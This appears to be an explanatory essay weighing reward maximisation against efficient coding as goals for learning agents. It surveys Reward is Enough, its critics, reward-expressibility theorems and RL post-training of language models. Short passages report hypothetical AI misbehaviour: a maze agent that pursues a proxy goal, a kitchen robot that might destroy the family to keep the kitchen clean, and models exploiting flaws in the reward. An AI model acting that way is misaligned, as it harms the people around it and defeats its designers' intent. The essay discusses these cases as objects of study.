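# Is maximising reward the right goal for learning agents? The case for and against, and the efficient-coding alternative

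## What do reward maximisation and efficient coding each claim?

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by acting. An agent, which may be an animal, a robot or a program, observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that measures how good the result was. In the standard theory, the agent's goal is to maximise its expected total reward. Efficient coding is the principle, taken from the study of the senses, that a system with limited resources should use them for the information that matters most and drop what is redundant. Some researchers now apply this principle to decisions as well as perception. They hold that an account of a learning agent has to include the resources it uses to represent the world, or even that an informational goal should replace reward.

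The dispute bears on generalisation, which is how well an agent acts in situations it did not meet in training. An agent that memorises each training situation separately can collect as much reward in training as one that learns what the situations have in common, but only the second is likely to act well in new situations. It is an open question whether the two agents should score differently on the objective.

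### Reward, policy and value in a small task

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) uses a textbook example, a grid four squares wide and three high with a wall filling one square. The agent starts at the bottom left and can move up, down, left or right. Entering the top-right square earns +1, and entering the square just below it earns −1. Entering either square ends the episode, and every other move earns 0.

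The *state* here is the square the agent occupies, and the *actions* are the four moves. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards that follow. Later rewards count for less because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, here 0.99, once for every move after the first. The shortest route to the good square takes five moves, so its return is 0.99⁴, or about 0.961. A seven-move route has a return of 0.941, and walking straight along the bottom row and up into the bad square has a return of −0.970.

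When a policy leaves something to chance, what counts is the *expected* return, the average over everything that might happen, and the expected return from a given state is that state's *value* under the policy:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Suppose an agent in the square to the left of the bad one goes up with probability 0.9 and right, into the penalty, with probability 0.1, and always takes the winning move from the square above. The value of its current square is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.791. If it always went up, the value would be 0.99. Reward maximisation means choosing the policy with the highest value. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal in nearly the same way, as maximising the expected sum of rewards, though its opening formula omits the discount.

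This formula doesn't include the resources needed to represent the grid. Murphy distinguishes the state of the world, the observation that reaches the agent, and the internal state on which the policy acts, then notes that a common simplification treats all three as the same. Under that simplification, the agent receives a ready-made representation of the world. Efficient coding takes into account the resources needed to form that representation.

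### Measuring information

The cost comes in bits. The *entropy* of a variable measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Identifying one of eight equally likely stimuli takes 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single it out. Identifying one of two equally likely classes takes 1 bit. If one class turns up seven times in eight, the entropy falls to 0.54 bits, because guessing the more common class is usually right.

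*Mutual information* is the number of bits one variable carries about another. Write S for the stimulus and Z for the agent's internal code, its *representation*. Then

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

where H(S|Z) is the uncertainty about the stimulus that remains once the code is known. Let the eight stimuli fall into two classes of four, and let Z record only the class. Four candidates remain, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, so the code carries 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

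Now attach a reward. There are two buttons, one for each class, and the correct button earns a point.

| What the code keeps | I(S;Z) | Best average score per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the eight stimuli | 3 bits | 1 |
| Which of the two classes | 1 bit | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0.5 |

On reward alone, the three-bit code and the one-bit code tie.

The same measure applies to the agent's actions. *Policy complexity* is I(S;A), the mutual information between states and actions. An agent that always presses the correct button has a policy complexity of 1 bit. If it presses the correct button only nine times in ten, whatever the stimulus, it loses a tenth of the points, but its policy complexity falls by nearly half, to 0.53 bits. *Policy compression* means giving up some reward to make actions depend less on the state, so that the policy stays within a capacity limit.

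In Abel's grid, the agent can discard much of the information about its location without losing any reward. It has a choice to make in nine squares. If it were equally likely to be in any of them, identifying the square would take 3.17 bits. But one optimal policy goes up in four of the squares, right in four and left in one, so its actions would give only 1.39 bits of information about the square.

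### What a computational goal is

To call reward maximisation the agent's "goal" is to speak at a particular level of description. The usual scheme comes from David Marr, who studied vision. The computational level states the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level gives the procedure and the representations it uses, and the implementation level covers the hardware or software that runs them. (The divisions are partly a matter of convention: Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four.)

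Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, apply Marr's levels to DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. Its computational goal is to produce actions that maximise a scalar reward. Its algorithm is Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action in each state and corrects those estimates from experience. Its implementation includes a neural network and a store of past moves. A very different algorithm can serve the same goal. R-Max, which Abel describes, builds a model of the environment and treats each move as yielding the maximum reward until it has enough data on that move. Niv and Langdon (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Marr*, report that many people regard reinforcement learning as the "poster child" for Marr's levels, since a computational theory of reward optimisation readily yields algorithms that resemble signals in the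 brain.

In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel point out that Marr asked for two things at the computational level: what a system computes, and why that computation suits its task in the world. Marr's example was a cash register, which uses addition because the order of the goods should not change the bill, and buying and returning an item should cost nothing. A few such conditions leave addition as the only candidate. Shagrir and Bechtel are arguing partly against the philosopher Frances Egan, who holds that the level supplies only the mathematical function. The "why" is hard to leave out of the dispute over reward, because several formulas can fit the same behaviour. Shagrir and Bechtel also stress that scientists usually have to discover a system's task by observation and experiment, and often revise their account of it later. A claim about a computational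 goal is therefore a hypothesis that can be wrong.

The levels also help to separate different complaints. Critics object that DQN has no concept of the ball or the paddle in the game Breakout. Hamrick and Mohamed see two objections in this. The first is about the objective, which does not include learning about objects, though anyone who wants that could add it. The second is about the network, which may represent separate objects poorly whatever the objective is. A failure to generalise could likewise come from the objective or the network, and it is easy to blame the objective for a fault in the network.

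### Three meanings of "the agent maximises reward"

"The agent maximises reward" can mean that the agent behaves in a way that maximises reward, that reward was the signal used to train it, or that the agent itself pursues reward. People arguing about reward often switch between these meanings.

As a description, reward maximisation means that the agent behaves as if it were maximising a certain reward. In *Reward is Enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that the abilities that make up intelligence "can be understood as subserving" the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel's memory for buried nuts makes sense as a way to limit hunger, whether or not anything in the squirrel's brain represents total future satiation.

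Any behaviour can be described as maximising some reward unless something restricts the choice of reward. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use the example of a bottle cap, which perfectly maximises an objective that scores 1 if the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. The description can explain behaviour only if the reward is fixed beforehand, on grounds other than that behaviour.

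As a statement about training, the sentence means that a learning algorithm adjusted the agent to raise its expected return. For an artificial agent this is a matter of record, since the programmers chose the reward signal, but it does not settle what goes on inside the trained agent. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised *for* by its training from what the system itself optimises, if anything. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The bottle cap does no such search, and in general neither does a network that classifies images, because the designers or the training procedure did the searching.

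The sentence can also mean that the agent is pursuing reward. Hubinger and colleagues use a maze to show how an agent trained on reward can pursue something else. Every door in the maze is red, and the agent is rewarded for reaching a door. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward, and no record of their training would distinguish them. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first agent heads for the doors and the second for the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues also mention evolution, though only as a loose analogy. It selected humans for genetic fitness, but humans generally don't much value the frequency of their genes.

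Alex Turner took the point further in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward when it must choose between getting reward and completing the task. Training need not produce such an agent, Turner argues, because reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. In an agent that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, those are mostly computations about rubbish and bins. Turner adds that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward, such as a full bin, just as strongly as it selects for collecting reward. Turner bases the argument on how training works, not on experiments, and limits it to methods that adjust a policy directly without building a model of the environment. Turner also grants that some people do care about reward for its own sake. The essay does establish that an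 agent trained on reward is not, by definition, an agent that pursues reward.

Most of the debate between reward maximisation and efficient coding is about which objective best describes what people and animals do, and which one a designer should use to train an agent. Answering these questions would not show what an agent pursues.

### Three strengths of the efficient-coding claim

The efficient-coding side also includes several different claims. The mildest keeps reward as the goal but adds a limit on capacity, so the agent seeks as much reward as it can get with the bits it has. Explanations of this kind are familiar in the sciences of the mind. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) describes normative models as starting from a system's goal and working out the optimal way to reach it under the constraints of the lower levels. Resource-rational analysis is similar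 and asks what mental processes a rational agent might use to solve a problem. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it blurs the line between the computational and algorithmic levels.

A bolder claim is that simplicity belongs in the objective as a second term, so that the agent gives up some reward for a simpler representation even when it has capacity to spare. Abel develops algorithms of this type, which trade the compression of states against the preservation of good behaviour. A later section gives the formula for this trade-off, but the eight stimuli show how a penalty on bits differs from a limit. If the agent has room for 3 bits, a pure reward maximiser has no reason to prefer the one-bit code to the three-bit code, since both score 1. If each bit used also subtracts 0.2 points, the one-bit code nets 0.8, the three-bit code 0.4, and guessing 0.5, so the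 agent should encode only the class.

When capacity is tight, a limit on capacity is much harder to distinguish from a penalty on each bit used, because both can lead to the same policy. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change something, such as by adding capacity. This should raise the score of an agent constrained by the limit, while an agent penalised for each bit might leave the extra capacity unused.

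The most radical claim is that a purely informational goal replaces reward, so any reward the agent collects is a by-product. Such a goal has to specify which information is worth having without referring to reward. "Use as few bits as possible" fails because an agent can achieve it perfectly by ignoring every stimulus. "Keep as much information as possible" ranks the three-bit code above the one-bit code, even though the extra bits bring no more reward. Silver and colleagues raise the related difficulty that unsupervised learning, which looks for structure in data without rewards or labelled answers, provides no goal for choosing actions.

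Reward stays in the objective whether capacity is treated as a limit or simplicity is added as a second term, so evidence for either doesn't support replacing reward. Suppose people in the button task respond alike to all the stimuli in a class and lose a few points through careless presses. A capacity limit could explain this, and so could a penalty on bits. In both explanations, one button is still better than the other because of the points. Support for replacing reward would require behaviour that an informational goal predicts and that no reward fixed in advance predicts, with or without a capacity limit or a penalty on bits.

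## Why think that maximising reward is enough?

Researchers have usually given each ability its own goal, such as finding the equilibrium of a game for social intelligence, parsing and tagging sentences for language, and labelling objects correctly for perception. In *Reward is Enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, then all at DeepMind, proposed a single goal instead. They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that a reward signal can represent a wide variety of goals. They argue that in a complex environment, an agent needs perception, memory, planning and other abilities to collect a lot of almost any kind of reward. An agent that does so has these abilities because they help it collect reward.

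Their main example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation, the opposite of hunger. To keep its hunger low, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels about where they are. The reward doesn't specify any of these skills, but the squirrel needs them because its world has loose soil, bad weather, thieves and nuts of different shapes. Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward matters surprisingly little, since a squirrel that maximised its survival time or its number of offspring would need much the same skills. They also imagine an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects and ends up studying tides, quarrying stone and founding a pebble-collecting company.

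"Reward is enough" argues that reward, unlike a separate goal for each ability, explains what the ability is for. An animal needs to tell crocodiles from logs because crocodiles eat animals, and a mistake is more dangerous when it is swimming than when it is walking. Similarly, a miner needs words for the stability of rock, and a farmer needs words for the fertility of soil. Some knowledge has to be innate, because a newborn gazelle must run from a lion before it has had time to learn. But a human may be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and no brain could hold in advance everything that either life might require, so humans have to learn the rest.

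The best evidence in the paper comes from Go. Earlier programmers treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. DeepMind's AlphaZero had one reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it learned all three together, including opening sequences that were new to human players. But Go is far simpler than a squirrel's environment, so applying this result to squirrels is an extrapolation.

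The agent in *Reward is Enough* has a limited memory or a limited number of neurons, and limited time to compute. For example, a lion may attack while the agent is still deciding whether to run. The paper is therefore compatible with the mildest efficient-coding claim, that capacity is limited, but its objective includes no separate penalty on the bits used.

### Generalisation in a single stream of experience

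Machine-learning researchers usually test generalisation by moving a system from one problem to another, for example from photographs to paintings. Silver and colleagues instead consider an agent that lives in one complex environment, where it meets different things at different times. A fruit-eating animal may come upon a new tree every day, and it may get hurt, live through a drought or face an invasive species. Nobody divides its life into labelled tasks, or into a training period and a test. If it can't apply what it learned from earlier trees to today's tree, it goes hungry, so failing to generalise means getting less reward.

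This partly answers the puzzle about the agent that memorises each training situation separately. That agent ties with one that generalises only because scoring stops when training does. If experience continues without a break, so does the scoring, and the memoriser falls behind when it meets a new tree. The account therefore explains why generalisation is worth having, but not how an animal that has seen only the old trees comes to treat a new one correctly, since every rule that fits the old trees has earned the same reward so far. A later section discusses this problem.

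### The hypothesis and the conjecture

Critics of *Reward is Enough* often run two of its claims together. The hypothesis is that abilities serve reward. It concerns agents that already do well, whether evolution, a designer or some undiscovered algorithm made them so. The conjecture is that an agent that learns by trial and error to maximise reward will, in a rich enough environment, actually develop general intelligence. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take. They accept that it depends on the environment, the algorithm and the assumptions built into it, and that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. (Whether a reward can express every goal is a separate matter, which the next section covers.)

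The hypothesis could be true even if the conjecture is false. Collecting the most pebbles might well require a company, but an agent that starts with random movements might never pick up a pebble, and so would have no reward to learn from. Silver and colleagues reply that although reward is the agent's only goal, an effective agent can learn from much more than reward. It can learn to predict its future reward, which gives it feedback long before the reward arrives. It can also learn to predict what it will observe and plan with those predictions, or it can watch other agents.

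### Does the hypothesis explain too much?

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat calls the argument circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure that success by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. Roitblat compares them to the character in Molière who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. A related objection is that any behaviour, even a bottle cap's, maximises some reward.

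Silver and colleagues anticipated the second charge. They grant that a designer can produce any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for example by rewarding each grammatical sentence, but they hypothesise that abilities also appear when the reward is for something else. This is a good reply when somebody fixed the reward beforehand. AlphaZero, for example, learned to balance influence against territory although its reward included nothing for doing so.

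It works less well for animals, because nobody sets a squirrel's reward. Silver and colleagues suggest satiation, survival, freedom from pain and reproduction as possible rewards, and add that almost any of them would do. That makes it hard to think of an observation that would count against the hypothesis. If a squirrel lacked some ability, a defender could always conclude that its environment didn't require it. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, finds reward maximisation admirably simple as a definition of intelligence, but hard to test when comparing people with machines. A program may play a puzzle game purely for points, while a person gives up some points to have more fun. The score is then not the person's reward, which nobody has a good way to measure.

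### The kitchen robot and the cost of seeing

Another example in *Reward is Enough* is a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness. Silver and colleagues expect it to learn to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, and even to talk children into making less mess. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, answers that it might instead destroy the utensils, the pets and the family so that the kitchen stays clean forever. To prevent this, a designer has to add constraints, and check them again when a parakeet or a toddler joins the household. The designer can't let the robot learn by trial and error that it mustn't kill. Glukhov concludes that reward is incomplete because people have to supply so much besides it.

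This objection doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a robot that could outwit and destroy a household would have plenty of ability. It is a much better objection to building such a robot, and it applies to the pebble collector too.

Glukhov's argument about perception comes closer to the subject of efficient coding. Every sense costs something to maintain. Better eyesight might bring a web-building spider more prey, but good eyes are expensive, and the spider makes do with an excellent sense of touch and vibration. Glukhov gives a formula for the simplest way to protect a signal from noise, which is to send it several times:

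R(N) ∝ −αfᴺ − βN

Here N is the number of times the signal is sent, f is roughly the chance of an error in one transmission, α is the penalty for an error that gets through, and β is the penalty for each transmission. If f = 0.1, α = 100 and β = 1, then sending the signal once scores −11, twice −3 and three times −3.1, so sending it twice is best. If α is ten times as large, sending it three times is best.

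Glukhov argues that there is no objective way to put α and β in the same units, so someone has to settle the trade-off separately for each agent and environment. This is the kind of specialised problem that a single reward was supposed to replace. The argument seems wrong for animals. A spider needs food to maintain its eyes, and it loses food when it misses prey, so its environment determines the trade-off. *Reward is Enough* accounts for demands of this sort, such as the energy and time an animal spends turning its head to check for predators. Glukhov has a point about artificial agents. If a robot's reward is cleanliness and its electricity is free, the reward doesn't determine how much to penalise a bit of sensing, so the designer has to decide.

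Glukhov then turns to block codes, which add a few check digits computed from a whole group of data. To protect four bits against any single error, a code that repeats everything three times sends twelve bits, while Richard Hamming's block code sends seven. Glukhov argues that adding repetitions is mere optimisation, whereas block codes are an invention that no agent trained on a single reward could have come up with. Maximising R(N) will never produce a block code, but that is because the formula allows only the number of repetitions to vary. If an agent could try any code and were penalised for both errors and length, the seven-bit code would get a higher reward than the twelve-bit one wherever errors were rare and the penalty for length was high. The formula therefore doesn't show that reward would fail to favour the better code.

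### What the designers supplied

Roitblat argues more generally that reward selects among alternatives but doesn't create them. A mouse put in a cave won't learn to fly and navigate by sonar. AlphaZero's makers gave it the rules of the game, a network that turns a board position into a probability for each move, a method for searching the tree of possible moves, and itself as an opponent, though they described it as learning from a blank slate. It never had to discover that it was playing a game, or that players take turns. Roitblat also recalls the behaviourists' pigeons, which readily learned to peck a lit key for grain. Years later, researchers found that pigeons in a dark box will peck a lit key even without a reward.

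This is a strong objection to the conjecture. AlphaZero is one of the conjecture's main pieces of evidence, and it shows that trial and error can be enough once somebody has represented the problem well. The objection doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the hypothesis allows for innate knowledge and doesn't specify how the agent works. However, Roitblat goes too far in treating selection as unable to produce anything new. AlphaZero found new openings by selecting among combinations of the individual moves its designers supplied.

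### One number for many needs

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that agents maximise reward but deny that a single number can represent it. Animals have to eat, drink, avoid pain and find company, and these needs conflict. *Reward is Enough* suggests that a single number can stand for a weighted combination of objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues point out that weighted sums miss some sensible compromises.

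Suppose a self-driving car can take one of three routes, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) out of ten for speed and safety. A passenger who wants every trip to be tolerably fast and tolerably safe will choose the third. But no weighted sum of the two scores ranks that route first. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the third route always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5.

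No weighted sum works in this example, but another single-number reward does. If the reward equals the lower of the two scores, the third route gets 4 and the others get 0. Vamplew and colleagues raise a harder case, strict priority, in which no gain in speed can make up for any loss of safety. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) likewise warns that scalar rewards may be unable to express some goals. The next section discusses these limits.

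Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one, so even if some region of the brain puts everything on a common scale, the relative values keep changing. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Silver and colleagues count the agent's body as part of its environment, so a single reward can depend on how hungry or thirsty the body is. Vamplew and colleagues concede that evolution, which selects only for reproduction, produced creatures with many separate drives, and that an artificial agent with one reward might similarly develop several internal rewards. But they think it is more practical to design the agent with several from the start.

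Their most useful objection concerns generalisation. An agent that observes only one number may cope with new situations, but it has no information to use if the reward itself changes. The fruit-eating animal meets new trees, but its reward stays the same because it always wants fruit. An agent that observes several rewards can learn about them all, even those that don't matter to it yet, and so can switch almost at once when its priorities change. Efficient coding has the same weakness as learning from a single reward. If the experimenter in the button task started paying people to identify individual stimuli, those who had kept only the class would have to start again, while those who had kept all three bits could adapt quickly.

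### From human data to experience

Silver and Sutton returned to the subject four years later in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), after language models had overtaken the approach they favoured. They admit that the reinforcement-learning systems of the 2010s, though successful at games, "did not leap the gap" between simulated problems with exact rewards and an open-ended world without them. Training on human text gave systems a far wider range of competences. This is a considerable concession for the conjecture, because the generality came mostly from that text rather than from trial and error.

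Silver and Sutton argue that the approach based on human data now has its own limit. If people judge an agent's actions before seeing the results, the agent can't discover strategies that they fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton want rewards based on consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring agent, or heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

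In a proposal relevant to Glukhov's kitchen robot, Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine the measured signals to suit the user's goal, and that the user's satisfaction could correct that choice over time. If an agent started turning everything into paperclips, people would, with luck, complain early enough for its reward to change. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. The proposal also depends on the human judgement that Glukhov said a reward could not do without, although they point out that the user's feedback can be treated as the single overall reward. They still hold that one signal "may be sufficient to induce broadly capable intelligence". Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which raised around a billion dollars in its first funding round, according to the blog post *Era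 of Experience* (2026).

### What reinforcement learning adds to current models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model produces answers to a prompt, a person or program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, give the usual objective as maximising

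E[r(x, y)/c − D(π‖π_ref)]

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and c is a constant. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an informational measure of how far the model's policy π has moved from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. So even here the objective isn't reward alone. The model gives up some reward to stay close to where it started, though the purpose is to keep its language fluent and stop it exploiting flaws in the reward, not to save bits.

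Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a comparison by Yue and colleagues of models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did much better on a single attempt, but the original models often caught up when given enough attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128, so reinforcement learning may only be making rare successes common. Shao and colleagues, whose work Clay and colleagues discuss, found that one family of models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the ability must already have been in the model.

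Clay and colleagues tested the idea directly by training models to produce a particular film quotation, with a reward only for getting it right. A model that already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time made no progress for some 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned, because it produced the quotation too rarely to receive a useful signal. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), a theoretical paper, reaches a similar conclusion for rewards that depend only on the final answer. In the worst case, improving significantly on the pretrained model can take exponentially many reward queries.

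Clay and colleagues, however, found that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the original model almost never shows, provided the reward gives accurate credit for partial progress. In the quotation task, that reward measured how many edits separated the model's output from the target. But whoever writes such a reward must already have the answer, so this is weak support for the idea that a simple reward is enough. Experiments by Yuan and colleagues, which Qu describes, provide better support. They taught a model two functions separately, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to apply one to the result of the other, which it had never seen done. But in Qu's own experiments with three small models, models that had mastered every component skill still failed to improve if they never happened to produce a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples was enough for them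 to start improving.

Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or amplifies them therefore depends on what pretraining has left within reach, as Qu argues. These experiments mostly use small models and artificial tasks, and they don't measure how much pretraining and reinforcement learning each contribute to the largest commercial systems. AlphaProof suggests that reinforcement learning can contribute a large share where a program can check every answer, though it too began with human proofs.

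The success of pretraining also raises a problem for the original argument. Silver and colleagues reasoned that pursuing a simple goal in a rich enough world requires many abilities. Predicting text is a simple goal, human writing is a rich source of data, and the resulting models can write poems, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents. *Reward is Enough* defines the problem as one of acting in a world and learning from the results, which a model doesn't do in pretraining, even if each correct prediction is called a reward. The richness of the data may explain the models' abilities as much as the choice of goal does. If so, the argument doesn't favour reward over other simple goals.

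## Which goals can be written as a reward?

Before co-writing *Reward is Enough*, Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which is about goals rather than abilities. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives, its reward. If the hypothesis covers every goal, a preference for simple policies can be written into the reward as a penalty on the bits a policy uses. If it doesn't, an agent that gives up reward for simplicity has a different kind of goal from a reward maximiser.

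In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, where a history is everything the agent observes and does, in order. Because outcomes can depend on chance, the preferences also have to cover lotteries, such as a coin flip between two histories. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, the lottery it produces always ranks higher. The reward has to be *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the latest observation and action, and the discount factor may vary from step to step.

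### The five conditions

*Completeness* means that for any two lotteries, the goal either ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good. Someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies this condition, but someone who thinks justice and mercy can't be compared violates it, because they neither prefer one to the other nor consider them equally good.

*Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate must also prefer an apple to chocolate.

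*Independence* concerns lotteries that have a part in common. Suppose one coin yields an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, while another coin with the same bias yields a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should choose the first coin, whatever the bias, because the coins differ only in what heads yields. People don't always choose this way. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) mentions the Allais paradox, in which many people take a certain prize over a gamble but switch to the gamble when the experimenter removes the same chance of winning from both options.

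*Continuity* means that there is always a break-even point. If someone ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate third, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate must be exactly as good as the banana. Strict priority violates this condition. A passenger who puts safety absolutely before speed prefers a fast, safe trip to a slow, safe one, and the slow trip to a crash. A gamble between the fast trip and a crash is worse than the slow trip if there is any chance of a crash, and better if there is none, so there is no break-even point.

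Vamplew and colleagues were right that strict priority is a hard case for single-number rewards. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies goals without continuity. The reward becomes a list of numbers compared in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. If safety comes first and speed second, speed matters only when two policies are equally safe. The paper also gives a simple condition under which the reward needs at least two numbers.

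John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced these four conditions. They proved that a goal satisfies them exactly when each outcome can be given a *utility*, a number whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the goal does. The change in utility at each step can then serve as the agent's reward. But that reward may depend on the entire history, in which case an agent with limited memory couldn't compute it.

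Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, to make the reward Markov. Imagine that a fair coin decides which of two films an agent will watch, one good and one dull, and that an advertisement has to precede one of them. If there is no discounting, the agent shouldn't mind which film has the advertisement, because the chance of sitting through it is one half either way. With discounting, the delay shrinks the difference between the films. In general, if t is a first step and A and B are two possible continuations, then

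u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

where u is utility and γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. The first step can therefore weaken a preference but never reverse it. Someone who wants coffee after tea and tea after coffee violates the condition.

The *Markov Reward Theorem* is that a Markov reward can represent a goal if and only if the goal satisfies all five conditions. When it does, the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest, the usual formula for the return. Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient method for constructing the reward from the preferences. So the reward hypothesis is true of only some goals, and the remaining question is whether a goal worth having could violate one of the conditions. The Allais paradox doesn't settle that, because people may choose in ways that serve their goals badly.

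### Tasks without a Markov reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. They imagine a designer who divides the possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, then looks for a reward under which the acceptable policies are the best. In one example, the designer cares what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. No reward can express this, because policies that differ only in that state collect the same return. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks from the start, because these policies also produce identical histories.

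Their other example is more instructive. There are two states and two actions, and the designer wants the agent to take a different action in each state, without minding which goes where. The difficulty is easiest to see if the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Each state then contributes its own share of the return, so if the actions are L and R,

V(L,R) + V(R,L) = V(L,L) + V(R,R)

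where V(L,R) is the return from taking L in the first state and R in the second. If both policies on the left are the best possible, both policies on the right must be equally good. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the fifth condition, because the right action in one state depends on what the agent does in the other. Memory solves it. If the state includes the agent's previous action, a Markov reward can pay for doing the opposite.

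The same equation shows that no reward can make the two policies on the right the only optimal ones. Those policies ignore the state, so preferring them is a basic form of preference for simplicity. Abel and colleagues give a similar example on a grid, where the agent must always move in the same direction, but any direction is acceptable. Four policies do this, and no Markov reward can make all four better than the rest. If the action on every square counts, these are also the only deterministic policies whose actions carry no information about the agent's location.

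Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed as a reward, and the proportion tended to grow as the acceptable policies became less alike. For any finite environment, the designer can check in advance with an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or establishes that none exists.

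One of their theorems shows that a task can be expressible as a reward in each of several environments without any single reward expressing it in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward, even though one exists for each environment.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), Skalse and Abate set the demanding standard that a reward must rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. If only the best policy mattered, the question of which goals can be written as a reward would be trivial, because every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. Skalse and Abate argue that the ranking of imperfect policies matters because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment.

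By this standard, a goal that combines several rewards has a single Markov reward only if it ranks policies by a weighted sum of those rewards. In the example of the self-driving car, whose routes scored (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety, a reward equal to the lower score on each trip favoured the third route. But no fixed reward for each trip can reproduce the ranking of a passenger who cares about the lower of the two *averages* over many trips. For that passenger, alternating between the first two routes is better than the third, because it gives averages of 5 and 5 rather than 4 and 4. Always using just one of the first two is worse than the third, because one of the averages is then 0. A fixed reward that makes each of the first two routes worse than the third also makes any mixture of them worse.

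Risk aversion is also hard to express as a Markov reward. Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than an even chance of $2,000,000. Utility theory handles this by letting each extra dollar count for less. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can adjust an existing return in this way, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more. If two rewards rank every possible sequence of states and actions alike, their returns can differ only in scale and starting point. A Markov reward falls short because a cautious agent's next choice may depend on how much it has already won. Including the running total in the state solves the problem, much as memory helped with the two-state task.

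Skalse and Abate also discuss goals that concern what an agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start". An ordinary reward can express this goal in any one known environment, since a designer could list the states from which the agent can return and penalise all others. But no single reward expresses it in every environment, so a designer who trains a robot in simulation would have to make a new list for the real world, even though the robot was meant to learn about its surroundings itself.

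### Is simplicity a goal of this kind?

Suppose an agent sees a red or a green light, each equally often, and responds by pressing a red or a green button. One policy always matches the colour of the light, and another always mismatches it. Under either policy, you can tell from the button which light was on, so the policy complexity I(S;A) is 1 bit. An even mixture of the two policies makes all four combinations of light and button equally common, so the button gives no information about the light and the complexity is 0 bits.

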